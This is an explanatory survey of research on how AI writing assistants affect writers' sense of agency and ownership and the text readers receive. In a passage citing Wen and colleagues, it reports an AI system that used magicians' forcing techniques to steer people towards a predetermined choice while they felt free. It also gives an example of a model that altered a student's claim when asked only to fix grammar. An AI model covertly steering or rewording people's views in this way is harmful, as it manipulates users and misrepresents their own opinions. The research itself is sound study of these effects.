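# Long-Term Effects of AI Writing Assistants on Writers' Agency and Authorship, and on Their Readers

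## What AI writing assistants do, and what "long-term" means

An AI writing assistant is software that uses a language model to suggest, draft or revise text for a person. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and by repeating that prediction it can write a sentence or a whole essay. People use these assistants for emails, schoolwork, reports and fiction, and many report feeling less control over the text and less sense that it is theirs. Researchers studying long-term effects examine whether these feelings last, grow or fade with sustained use, and whether the quality and variety of the text readers receive also change.

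The polling company YouGov found in 2026 that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025 (*Who uses AI to write?*). Over the same period, the share who use it at least once a week rose from 12% to 17%.

### Kinds of assistance

The kinds of assistance differ mostly in how many words the software produces between one human decision and the next. Next-word prediction, familiar from phone keyboards, offers a word or short phrase, and the writer taps it or types something else. The writer decides on nearly every word, although the software supplies some of the options. With sentence suggestions, a writer may accept twenty words in one keystroke without considering them individually. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) lists interface details that shape the writer's experience, including when suggestions appear, how much text each contains, and how writers accept or revise them.

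In chat-based drafting, the writer describes what they want and the model writes all of the text, which the writer often leaves unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions in three forms: a rating from 0 to 100, a few bullet points, and a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave one of the three to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph, and then asked the participant to edit that paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were slight. The median overlap between the edited paragraphs and the model's versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical text.

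The pattern at work looks similar, though people may take more care over text they send to a boss or a client. US workers told the research group Epoch AI in 2026 that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions, and made larger revisions to 27%. These figures cover all kinds of work tasks, so they are only a rough guide to writing.

In revision, the writer supplies a draft and the model returns an altered one. This can change more than it seems to, because the model generates the passage afresh and can replace any of the writer's words. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, give the example of a student who had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When they asked a model only to correct the grammar, it removed the "perhaps" and added a condition, that the country would be ready once it could introduce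 the cars efficiently.

Agents produce the most text per human decision. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own. Given a brief, it can search, outline, draft and check, then return a finished document. The person chooses the aim and decides whether to accept the result. Use is moving in this direction, at least at work, where people are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

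Some assistants help with thinking and leave the wording to the writer. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) classifies assistants by whether the writer asks for help or the system offers it unprompted, and by whether the help concerns the text or the ideas behind it. Autocomplete offers text unprompted. A chatbot that a writer asks for counterarguments helps with ideas on request. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that offers unprompted help with ideas. Writers set up "partners" that comment in situations the writers specify, such as when a claim lacks evidence. The tool can also change the wording, because a writer who likes a comment can have the software apply it directly to the document.

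### Planning, drafting and revising

The usual account of how people write comes from Linda Flower and John Hayes, who in 1981 divided writing into planning, translating ideas into text (drafting), and reviewing (revising). Writers do not go through these in order. They plan again halfway through a draft, and revising a paragraph can overturn the plan. An assistant can take over any of the three, and what the writer gives up depends on which. A writer who hands over only the planning still writes the sentences but does not devise the argument, and one who hands over only the drafting does the reverse.

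Americans who use AI to write are more likely to use it for planning and revising than for drafting. In the August 2025 YouGov poll, 50% said they used it to generate ideas and 48% to revise particular sentences or phrases. Fewer used it to write parts of a document (35%) or whole documents that they then edited (18%), and 8% had it write whole documents that they sent without editing. Among frequent users, 35% had AI write entire documents that they edited and sent, compared with 10% of occasional users.

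Students show less preference for any one stage. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), 75% of the students surveyed reported habitually using AI in written assessments. Their use was spread fairly evenly across the stages of writing, but each student tended to concentrate on a few. Some used AI early, for ideas, sources and planning, some used it late, for drafting and reviewing, and others did both.

Requests logged during a task are more reliable evidence than writers' recollections. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) recorded 357 requests from 100 people who could use a chat assistant while writing. Editing accounted for 38% of the requests, drafting for 30%, opinions and help with the story for 14%, and spelling or grammar for 3%. These percentages are a poor measure of how much of the final text came from the model, because one request for a full story can yield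 more words than twenty requests to tighten a sentence.

### From writer to text to reader

Concern about long-term effects rests on three linked claims. The first is that working with an assistant changes how writers understand their own role, including how far they feel in control, whether the text feels like their own, and what they believe they could do without help. The second is that the text changes in quality, style, or similarity to other people's writing. The third is that these changes affect readers, who may judge the writer differently, learn something different, or adopt the phrasing themselves.

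Evidence for one link is not necessarily evidence for the next. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that Dhillon and colleagues compared suggestions of different lengths in 2024 and found that sentence-level suggestions did not improve the writing. Paragraph-level suggestions improved both quality and productivity, but writers felt less ownership and less satisfaction, which readers would not have seen in the text.

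Claims about effects on readers also need evidence about readers, not only about texts. Abdulhai and colleagues found that scores in AI-generated peer reviews at a 2026 machine-learning conference were a full point higher, on average, than those in human-written reviews. Learning whether this changed which papers the conference accepted would require studying the people who read the reviews and made the decisions.

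### Four time scales

"Long-term" can refer to quite different spans of time. The shortest that researchers study is a single session. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) is typical except for its length. Each participant spent about 90 minutes on a video call, with 15 minutes of introduction and warm-up before they read, wrote with AI suggestions, and filled in a questionnaire. Most experiments on assisted writing last under an hour, and most used models older than the ones people use now. Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, published in 2026, used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Such experiments measure people's reactions to an early encounter with a tool. Those reactions may last, or they may reflect the discomfort of people who have not yet learned when to ignore the suggestions.

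Zhang and colleagues had 16 people write with their tool for a week and keep diaries, and the participants often ignored its interventions to preserve their flow. A week counts as long in this field. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) points to work suggesting that studies of a week or more may give more reliable results on creative writing with AI. But *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), which covers one week of classroom use, describes its results as evidence of short-term uptake and reports no data on whether the gains would carry over to later assignments.

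To find out what effects remain after people stop using an assistant, researchers have them write without it, which is called an unaided test. Any effect of the earlier help that still appears is a carry-over effect, and it can be good or bad. In *Moving Beyond Review* (2026), students wrote a reflection in a session of about 50 minutes that included AI support for planning and drafting, and later wrote another without the support. The time since people stopped using the assistant is separate from how long they used it. A test like this one can show the after-effects of a single short session, while a study that follows people for a year without ever removing the assistant can show a great deal about their habits but almost nothing about what they can still do alone.

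The longest time scale is a career, and no experiment has lasted that long. ChatGPT became public only in November 2022, so even its earliest users have had it for about four years. Frequent users of AI at work say they now spend less time writing, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), an article from the polling company Gallup. If skill and confidence depend on practice, a small yearly loss could become a large one over decades, too slowly for a one-week study to detect. People could also put the time saved into planning and judgement and become better writers. For now, statements about careers are extrapolations from much shorter studies.

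### How researchers measure the effects

The strongest studies use random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to use one as they liked. Because chance formed the groups, they should be similar on average in skill, mood and opinions, so any later difference between them that is too large to be luck comes from access to the model.

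Random assignment protects only the comparison between the groups it created. Of the 55 people with access, 28 chose to let the model generate little or none of their text. Comparing heavy users with everyone else therefore compares people who chose how much to use the model, and those who relied on it more may have had less to say about money and happiness in the first place. Varying two things at once also makes results hard to interpret. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), participants got a direct answer for an analytical task and a looser, scaffolded suggestion for a creative one. The analytical suggestion influenced them more, but researchers can't tell from this design whether the reason was the task or the form of the help.

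To measure feelings, researchers usually have people rate a statement such as "I feel that this text is mine" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two people who feel the same way may give different ratings. This hardly matters when people are randomly assigned to groups, since generous and strict raters end up in both. But a person's own standard for a 5 may also shift over months, and that can matter a lot.

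A gap of half a point on such a scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ anyway. The standard deviation measures that spread: roughly, how far a typical person lies from the average. The people in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* took 3.57 conversational turns with their assistant on average, with a standard deviation of 3.23, so some barely consulted it and others went back many times. Researchers often express an effect in these units:

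d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose unaided writers average 5.0 on ownership, assisted writers 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then d is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average unaided writer feels more ownership than about 69% of the assisted ones. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

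Chance also produces differences between groups, and these tend to be larger in small studies. With groups of 45 and 55, the margin of error on d is about 0.4 in either direction. A study of that size could therefore measure an effect of 0.3 when the true effect is zero, or miss a modest real effect.

For texts, researchers need a number for how alike two of them are. They commonly feed each text to a model that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed starting point, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

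cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries.

A cosine similarity means little without a baseline, because two essays on the same question will resemble each other whoever wrote them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* compared the writing of people with and without AI help against the same reference text, so the resemblance due to the shared subject was present in both comparisons. Embeddings can also track how a text changes in revision. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and plotted the embedding of each draft before and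 after revision. When the students revised their own essays, the points moved a little, in many directions. When language models revised them, the points moved further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where none of the students' essays had been.

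## The sense of agency: feeling in control and judging oneself in control

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, their effects. Writers who say they feel less in control of a text they produced with AI are describing a weaker sense of agency. Haggard (2026) notes in *Sense of Agency* that people sometimes feel they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for what follows. So writers may have shaped a text much more or much less than their reported sense of control suggests.

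### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) divides the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is a person's automatic sense that an event is their own doing, which they have without forming any thought about it. The judgement of agency is a belief about who caused the event. It draws on the feeling, but also on the situation, the person's existing beliefs and social norms. Someone typing an email feels, without thinking about it, that they are producing the letters. If a colleague asks whether they wrote the email themselves, they have to make a judgement, and may consider how much of it came from ChatGPT and whether fixing the grammar counts.

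The comparator model is one explanation of the feeling of control. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict what the person will see, hear and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that they caused the event. A typist who presses "k" expects a "k" and gets one, several times a second. Pressing Tab to accept a suggested sentence adds perhaps twenty words with one movement, and the writer can predict those words only because they have just read them.

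Prediction can't fully explain the sense of control. Synofzik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When they heard each movement announced in advance, they felt considerable control over the hands, although they had sent no command to move them. Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines many cues from before and after an event and relies most on the most reliable ones. Predictions from movement usually dominate, but when they are weak, later cues such as how the action turned out count for more. If this is right, a writer's sense of control over a generated draft should depend heavily on what happens after the prompt, including whether the draft is any good. That is an extrapolation from evidence about movements, sights and sounds.

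### Intentional binding

Questionnaires capture judgements, so researchers who want to measure the feeling need something less direct. The most widely used measure is intentional binding, a distortion in how people perceive time. Haggard and two colleagues reported it in 2002, in an experiment that works like this:

1. A participant watches a clock hand turn and presses a key. A tone follows 250 milliseconds (a quarter of a second) later.
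2. The participant says where the hand was at the moment of the press or, in other rounds, at the moment of the tone.
3. In control rounds, the participant presses the key and hears no tone, or hears a tone without pressing anything. These rounds measure how people time each event on its own.
4. The researchers compare the two sets of answers. When the press causes the tone, people place the press slightly later than in the control rounds and the tone slightly earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter than it was.

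The size of the effect is the sum of the two shifts. In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013), 19 people pressed a button to sound a beep and perceived the 250-millisecond gap between press and beep as about 207 milliseconds, a binding effect of 43 milliseconds. When they tapped their own arm instead, the gap seemed to last only about 141 milliseconds. Haggard found no such shortening after passive movements, in which the participant's finger is moved for them, and this is the main reason for treating binding as a sign of agency.

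A quicker method drops the clock and has people estimate the length of the gap. Coyle used it in a study where participants clicked on targets with a mouse while software pulled the cursor towards the target, at four strengths ranging from no help to very obvious help. Each hit triggered a beep. Binding fell only once the help reached a certain level, even though the software had correctly inferred what the participants were trying to do. Autocomplete also predicts a person's aim and finishes the action for them. Coyle's result suggests that it could be right every time and still make the writer feel less in control.

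### Does binding measure agency?

Some psychologists doubt that intentional binding measures the sense of agency, because people may compress the time between any cause and its effect, even when they aren't the cause. Marc Buehner tested this idea in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) by having some people trigger a flash themselves while others saw a machine trigger it. Both groups expected the flash earlier than a baseline group did, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time* reports no significant difference between the two. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues found that binding in virtual reality was equally strong whether participants pressed a virtual button or watched a virtual hand press it.

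Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the virtual-reality experiment and got a different result. Their 26 participants estimated the gap at 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button and 335 when they watched a hand press it. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that Suzuki's participants had drifted towards middling answers because the gaps came in random order, so they had grouped the gaps by length. But they again found stronger binding when participants pressed the button after returning to random order with another 26 people, so the ordering doesn't explain why the two teams disagree.

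Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared three triggers that were about equally predictable: a voluntary movement, a passive movement and an outside event. People perceived a shorter gap between trigger and consequence, an effect called binding, after either kind of movement than after the outside event, but the effect was no stronger for voluntary movements than for passive ones. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), participants perceived the longer gaps as more compressed after passive movements than after their own, the reverse of the usual finding. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that binding mostly reflects how predictable a movement's consequences are.

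The largest pool of evidence still suggests that intention affects binding. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis that Haggard co-wrote, combined 75 published studies and found that both time shifts were larger for more voluntary actions. Published studies may overstate this effect, since null results are harder to publish. The shift in the outcome also depended on whether people saw or heard it, whether it was pleasant, and how long it took to arrive. Binding probably responds to intention and to several other things, so a difference in binding is good evidence of a difference in agency only when two situations match on those other things. Typing a sentence and prompting for one differ on nearly all of them.

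### Giving an instruction to a computer

Prompting a language model means giving an instruction and letting something else act on it. Pfister and colleagues studied this arrangement between people in *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014). A leader pressed a button that caused an effect, and a follower responded by pressing a second button, which caused another effect. The leader's answers showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person's answers showed binding for the final effect.

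Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the follower with a computer in two online experiments. In the first, they analysed data from 35 people. In each round, the participant pressed a key, heard a beep and then a synthetic voice saying "up", "down", "left" or "right", and saw a square move in that direction. In half of the 120 rounds the participant picked the direction with an arrow key, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random. The key press, beep, voice and movement were separated by three gaps of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, and after each round the participant estimated the length of one of them.

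Participants showed the binding effect by underestimating the gap between the key press and the beep. They made no clear error on the gap between the beep and the voice, and they overestimated the gap between the voice and the square's movement. Picking the direction made no difference to these estimates.

Didion and colleagues had doubts about this set-up because the beep came between the person and the computer, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. So in the second experiment, with 47 people analysed, they removed the beep and made the task a game. The voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way and won or lost 10 points. Participants again either picked the direction or left it to chance. After 18 rounds they also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character's movement.

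Participants perceived the gap between the key press and the voice as about 42 milliseconds shorter than its length would predict. The gap between the voice and the character's movement showed no binding, and it again made no difference whether participants or the computer had picked the direction. But this did make a large difference to the ratings. Participants mostly rated themselves as the cause of the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly did not when the computer had picked it, whether they won or lost points.

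The claim that binding was absent for the final movement needs some caution. Didion and colleagues tested what remained of each error after they subtracted the part predicted by the gap's length. These remainders normally average about zero across all rounds, so if they are negative for one gap, they tend to be positive for the other. The evidence is stronger that binding was weaker for the movement than for the voice, although Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern in the raw errors.

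The computer in these experiments also did exactly what participants told it, within a second, and Didion and colleagues say they cannot show that the results apply to more consequential tasks. Still, the contrast between the arrow keys and the space bar has a parallel in prompting. "Decline Friday's meeting, blame the deadline and offer Tuesday" specifies much of the outcome, while "write a reply" leaves it to the model. If the result carries over, writers who give detailed prompts will judge themselves to be the cause of the email more often than writers who give vague ones, even if their immediate feeling of having produced it is no stronger. Didion and colleagues suggest adding friction to software so that people stop and consider their responsibility for what they ask a computer to do.

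### Wegner's three conditions

The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that people feel they willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. In their account, the thought must come shortly before the action (priority), match the action (consistency), and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity).

Wegner and Wheatley give the example of a person looking at a tree on a windless day who thinks that a branch is about to move, and then it does. If this happened twice, the person would start to feel that they were moving the branch. They would lose that feeling if the thought came after the movement, if something else moved, or if they noticed a lumberjack who could be moving it. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that the thought has to occur within about 3 to 30 seconds of the action. Three seconds is roughly how long a perception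 lasts before the mind wanders, and 30 seconds is how long people can hold an item in memory without rehearsing it.

One experiment tested priority with 51 students. Each student shared a computer mouse with another person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and together they moved a cursor around a picture of small objects. The student heard words such as "swan" through headphones. In some rounds the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Students who had heard "swan" just before the stop tended to believe they had intended to stop there.

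People can also attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments in which students tried to sense a partner's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf. The partner heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students answered 87% of easy questions correctly, yet attributed 37% of the influence over the answers to the partner. An AI writing assistant is a much more believable source of answers than the partner was, so some writers may underestimate their own contribution.

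The three conditions lead to different predictions for different kinds of assistance. Suppose a writer is about to type "thank you for your patience" and the software suggests those words. The writer should feel fully in control, because the thought came first, it matches the words, and they can rule out the software as a cause since they would have typed the phrase anyway. But a writer can't always tell whether the thought came before the suggestion. Reading the suggestion puts the words in mind a moment before the key press, much as the headphones did with "swan". The writer may then believe they were about to type a phrase they would never have produced on their own.

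Now suppose the software offers "we value your flexibility as our timeline evolves". The phrase matches the writer's intention to thank the reader, but the writer had not thought of the wording. They should feel that they decided to thank the reader and chose to accept the phrase, but not that they came up with it. A questionnaire that has writers rate "control" once, for the whole text, would not separate deciding what to say, accepting a phrase and coming up with it.

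A writer who prompts for a whole draft only partly meets the conditions. They have the general idea first, and the draft may match it, but they never had the individual sentences in mind, and the model is an obvious alternative cause of the text. If an AI agent takes several minutes, the draft also arrives well outside the 30-second window. A detailed prompt improves consistency, which fits the higher ratings that Didion and colleagues found for specific instructions.

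Synofzik and colleagues object that an inference made after an action comes too late to explain the immediate feeling of agency, since the brain has to continuously distinguish the effects of its own actions from outside events. They add that even crickets can distinguish the sounds they make from other sounds, and crickets probably don't reason about their intentions. Wegner's conditions are therefore better suited to predicting how writers will answer a questionnaire than how they feel while typing.

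### Choices that feel free

A writer who accepts a suggestion has made a choice, but people can feel free while someone else steers the result. Magicians rely on this when they use forcing, a group of techniques that lead a spectator to a particular card while the spectator believes they chose it freely. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes three kinds of forcing. Magicians can make one card more likely to be picked, for instance by placing it within easy reach. They can let the spectator cut the deck anywhere but ensure that the cut doesn't affect which card appears. Or they can decide afterwards what the spectator's choice meant, so that pointing at a card counts as keeping it or discarding it, whichever suits the trick. In experiments on these techniques, many spectators reported feeling free and in control.

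An assistant that puts one wording first in a list of three would work like a magician who puts one card within easy reach. The writer makes a real choice between real options, but the order still affects which wording ends up in the text. A tone menu whose settings all lead to nearly the same paragraph would be closer to a magician letting someone cut the deck when the cut has no effect on the trick.

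Toida cites a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which an AI system used magicians' techniques in conversation to steer people towards a predetermined target. It narrowed the options with questions and reframed people's answers, yet people still reported fairly high agency. A writer's high rating for control is therefore weak evidence that the assistant had no influence. Binding wouldn't reveal the influence either, because it concerns the link between an action and its outcome more than the source of the choice. But influence alone doesn't show that a writer lacked agency, because options always have to appear in some order, and a writer who weighs them and commits to one has still made a decision.

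### Bandura's broader account

For the psychologist Albert Bandura, agency is more than an experience. An agent intentionally influences their own life. *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (Bandura, 2007) lists four properties of agency. People form intentions that include plans for carrying them out (intentionality), and they set goals and anticipate the results of their actions (forethought). They also regulate their actions by the standards they hold themselves to (self-reactiveness), and they examine their own abilities, thoughts and purposes and make corrections (self-reflectiveness).

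By this account, how much a person typed matters less than what they did with the result. A novelist who plans for a month, rejects nine AI drafts and rewrites the tenth shows all four properties, though they might feel little immediate control over the sentences. Someone who types every word of a routine report may feel that control throughout but show hardly any forethought. Edit counts alone can't show whether the UK adults who mostly didn't edit AI-written paragraphs expressing their opinions had let self-regulation lapse or had checked the paragraphs and found them up to their standard.

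*Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) also describes proxy agency, in which people get others with the necessary skills or resources to act for them. Bandura had people and institutions in mind, but the idea fits prompting well. It treats delegation as an ordinary way of exercising agency, as when someone hires a lawyer to draft a contract.

Bandura's account also suggests how agency could decline slowly while each session feels fine. He holds that people need to believe they can produce an effect before they will try, or persist when it gets hard. A writer who always delegates may come to doubt that they can write without help, and stop attempting difficult pieces alone. This prediction concerns months and years, and at least one year-long study starts from Bandura's account.

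### From key presses to hours of writing

In most laboratory studies of agency, a person presses one button, hears one tone, and is the only cause of it. Writing an essay takes thousands of key presses, with outcomes ranging from a letter on the screen to an argument and perhaps a reader's change of mind a week later. Haggard gives the example of clicking a button on a travel website to arrange a trip abroad. The person controls both the click and the trip, but in different ways, and few experiments have examined how the two kinds of control are related. Muth's doctoral dissertation studied sequences of several steps, but these are still far shorter and simpler than a piece of writing.

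The key-press findings apply most directly to small acts with immediate effects, such as accepting a suggested phrase. They are much weaker evidence about a chat draft, because the gaps between action and effect in the binding experiments last less than a second and a draft can take much longer. They also can't show whether a whole essay feels under the writer's control. A writer might feel in control of every sentence but not of the argument, or dictate the argument precisely and feel little connection to the sentences.

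The split between feeling in control and judging oneself in control probably carries over to AI-assisted writing, since it appears in tasks as different as pressing keys and watching someone else's hands. Studies of AI-assisted writing mostly rely on questionnaires, so their reports of reduced control are judgements. Judgements depend partly on what people believe about AI and about what counts as writing, so the ratings could rise or fall as those beliefs change, even if people use the software in the same way. Researchers use separate scales to rate whether a text feels like one's own.

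Repeated use also makes binding harder to interpret. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although people who perform better tend to report more agency. If researchers followed writers for six months and found that binding had dropped, they could not tell whether the writers had lost control of the text or had got used to the tool. The experiments by Coyle and by Didion and colleagues used no language model and did not track people over weeks of practice, so they can't show whether an initial loss of control fades.

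## Psychological ownership: when a text feels like one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. It differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused something. A secretary who types a dictated letter controls every key press but probably doesn't feel that the letter is theirs. A novelist may feel that a book is theirs even after an editor has changed many of its sentences.

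### Three routes to "mine"

Researchers who study AI-assisted writing often borrow a theory of psychological ownership that the management scholars Pierce, Kostova and Dirks developed for workplaces. Their article *The State of Psychological Ownership* traces the feeling that something is one's own to three motives: wanting to have an effect on the world, to express who one is, and to have a place of one's own. Their separate article *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* proposes three routes by which the feeling develops.

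One route to psychological ownership is control. The more a person can decide about a thing, the more it feels like theirs, so an employee who chooses how to do a job should feel more ownership of it than one who follows a rulebook. Another is intimate knowledge. Pierce and colleagues cite the philosopher Simone Weil's example of a gardener who comes to feel that a garden belongs to him after working in it for long enough. The last is investment of the self, meaning the time, ideas, skill and energy a person puts in. Creating something is probably the most powerful form of investment, but people can also invest in things they did not create, as a mentor does in a protégé.

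Pierce and colleagues offered these as propositions for others to test. They also expected strong ownership to have costs, such as managers refusing to share information or decisions because they feel the organization is theirs. The gardener's feeling of ownership takes time to develop, whereas most writing experiments ask people about ownership minutes after they finish a short text.

The table below shows how far each kind of assistance leaves the three routes to ownership open. Its entries are inferences from the theory, because the theory predates AI writing assistants.

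| Kind of assistance | Control | Intimate knowledge | Investment of self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Open | Open | Almost fully open |
| Sentence suggestions | Narrower: the writer accepts or refuses wording | Narrower if the writer accepts without weighing the words | Narrower |
| Drafting by chat | Mostly limited to the prompt and later edits | Closed unless the writer studies the draft | Mostly limited to the prompt and later edits |
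| Revision of the writer's draft | Narrower for wording | Open for the argument, less so for changes the writer misses | Open, since the writer has already produced a draft |
| Agents | Limited to the aim and final approval | Closed unless the writer studies the result | Almost closed |
| Questions and comments | Open | Open | Open |

Writers differ in what makes a text feel like their own. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), some participants described ownership as seeing their own ideas in the text, and others as having done the writing themselves. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers and found a similar split between kinds of writing. Academics and others who care most about content wanted to keep control of the planning, while creative writers wanted to keep control of the sentences. The same assistant could therefore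 leave one writer's sense of ownership intact and badly damage another's.

### What the experiments found

In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people each wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words: an email without AI, a proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model presented as "Emma", a style and tone coach. The assistant offered suggestions only when the writer asked, and at most one sentence at a time. After each text, participants rated their ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

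Ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Presenting the model as a coach therefore did little, if anything, to protect ownership. Writers rated the assisted tasks about 0.9 points easier on a 7-point scale. Roughly 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the model.

Half the participants had first supplied a sample of their own writing. The software identified five features of their style from it, such as tone and sentence structure, and prompted the model to match them. These participants rated their ownership about 0.43 points higher than the others, which made up for between two-fifths and half of the drop.

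The personalization result is more reliable than the drop, because the researchers randomly chose who got personalization. Everyone wrote the email without AI and the proposal and cover letter with it, so the drop is harder to interpret. People may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email whether or not they use AI.

*From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 253 people write short essays and giving different groups AI help at different stages. Every kind of help reduced ownership, with planning help reducing it only slightly and drafting help reducing it most. Ownership fell further where more of the text and ideas came from the AI, and essays with larger AI contributions were also better.

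Gero and colleagues also found that when the AI wrote a draft from a participant's own outline, it contributed significantly more ideas than when it helped with planning. An outline leaves whoever writes the sentences to choose the examples, the qualifications and the links between points. So a writer who plans an essay and has a model draft it gives up more of the thinking than the division of labour suggests.

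Earlier experiments found the same pattern with older models. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of essays and stories when ChatGPT generated the content than when they wrote alone or took the lead. They also felt less proud of the argumentative essays. *Ai.llude* (2024) reports that people felt less ownership of stories that contained more AI text, though the correlation was weak.

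The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the studies use different measures. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman (2025) point out that researchers have no compact, comparable way to measure ownership of creative work. An ownership score that averages in responsibility and emotional connection could fall because a writer feels less attached to the text, even if they would still readily call it theirs.

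### Leading and approving

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to use AI for and how. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one whose result felt like their own and one whose result did not. Of the 117 people who started the survey in August 2026, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished. Most were highly educated, and most used AI many times a day.

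Respondents tended to disown work they had merely approved. One who had reviewed the output was "in the loop" but "wasn't in charge". They kept their sense of ownership when they directed the work, went back and forth with the AI, or rewrote what it produced. A craftsperson who used AI to diagnose two car problems felt ownership of the diagnosis where they had steered the search, but not of the one where they had just received an answer. Bad output sometimes helped, because people worked out what they wanted by rejecting it.

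People could also feel strong ownership of things they could not have made alone. 42% said they could definitely have done the high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the low-ownership task. With fewer than 60 answers on each side, this gap has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so it could be much smaller. One respondent had turned their own novels into graphic novels with AI illustrations, and felt the same about the pictures as if they had hired an artist.

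The tasks also differed in ways unrelated to AI. Disowned work was often something the person hadn't wanted to do, such as a routine email, and they might have felt little ownership of it even if they had typed every word. The survey is best read as a source of hypotheses about why people disown work, as Wei and colleagues intended.

One of these hypotheses matches the theory's second route. Respondents felt little ownership of work they didn't understand, and one said they didn't even feel responsible for a codebase they had made with AI and might later have to fix. Similarly, a manager who sends out a thirty-page report without having followed its argument may not think of an error in it as their own.

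Whether the writer or the AI drafts first also seems to affect ownership. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health support groups. One participant described the work as split about evenly with the AI, and felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a reply themselves and then had the tool strengthen it. Two others felt they were only cleaning up the tool's text. These remarks come from a few participants, but they suggest that two people could feel very different degrees of ownership over texts with the same proportion of AI writing.

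### Authenticity and "love"

Researchers have also studied whether people recognize themselves in what they make. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three University of Essex studies with 651 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated both from 1 to 7. Writing and visual art were the most common kinds of work.

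People remembered feeling less authentic, or true to themselves, while making the AI-assisted work than while making the solo work. Their average authenticity ratings were 4.95 for AI-assisted work and 6.14 for solo work in the first study, and 4.97 and 6.21 in the second. They also agreed less with statements such as "This creation reflects who I am" about the AI-assisted work, by about 1.3 points in both studies. They reported more guilt, shame and disgust for the AI-assisted work, but the second study's averages for all three stayed below 2 out of 7.

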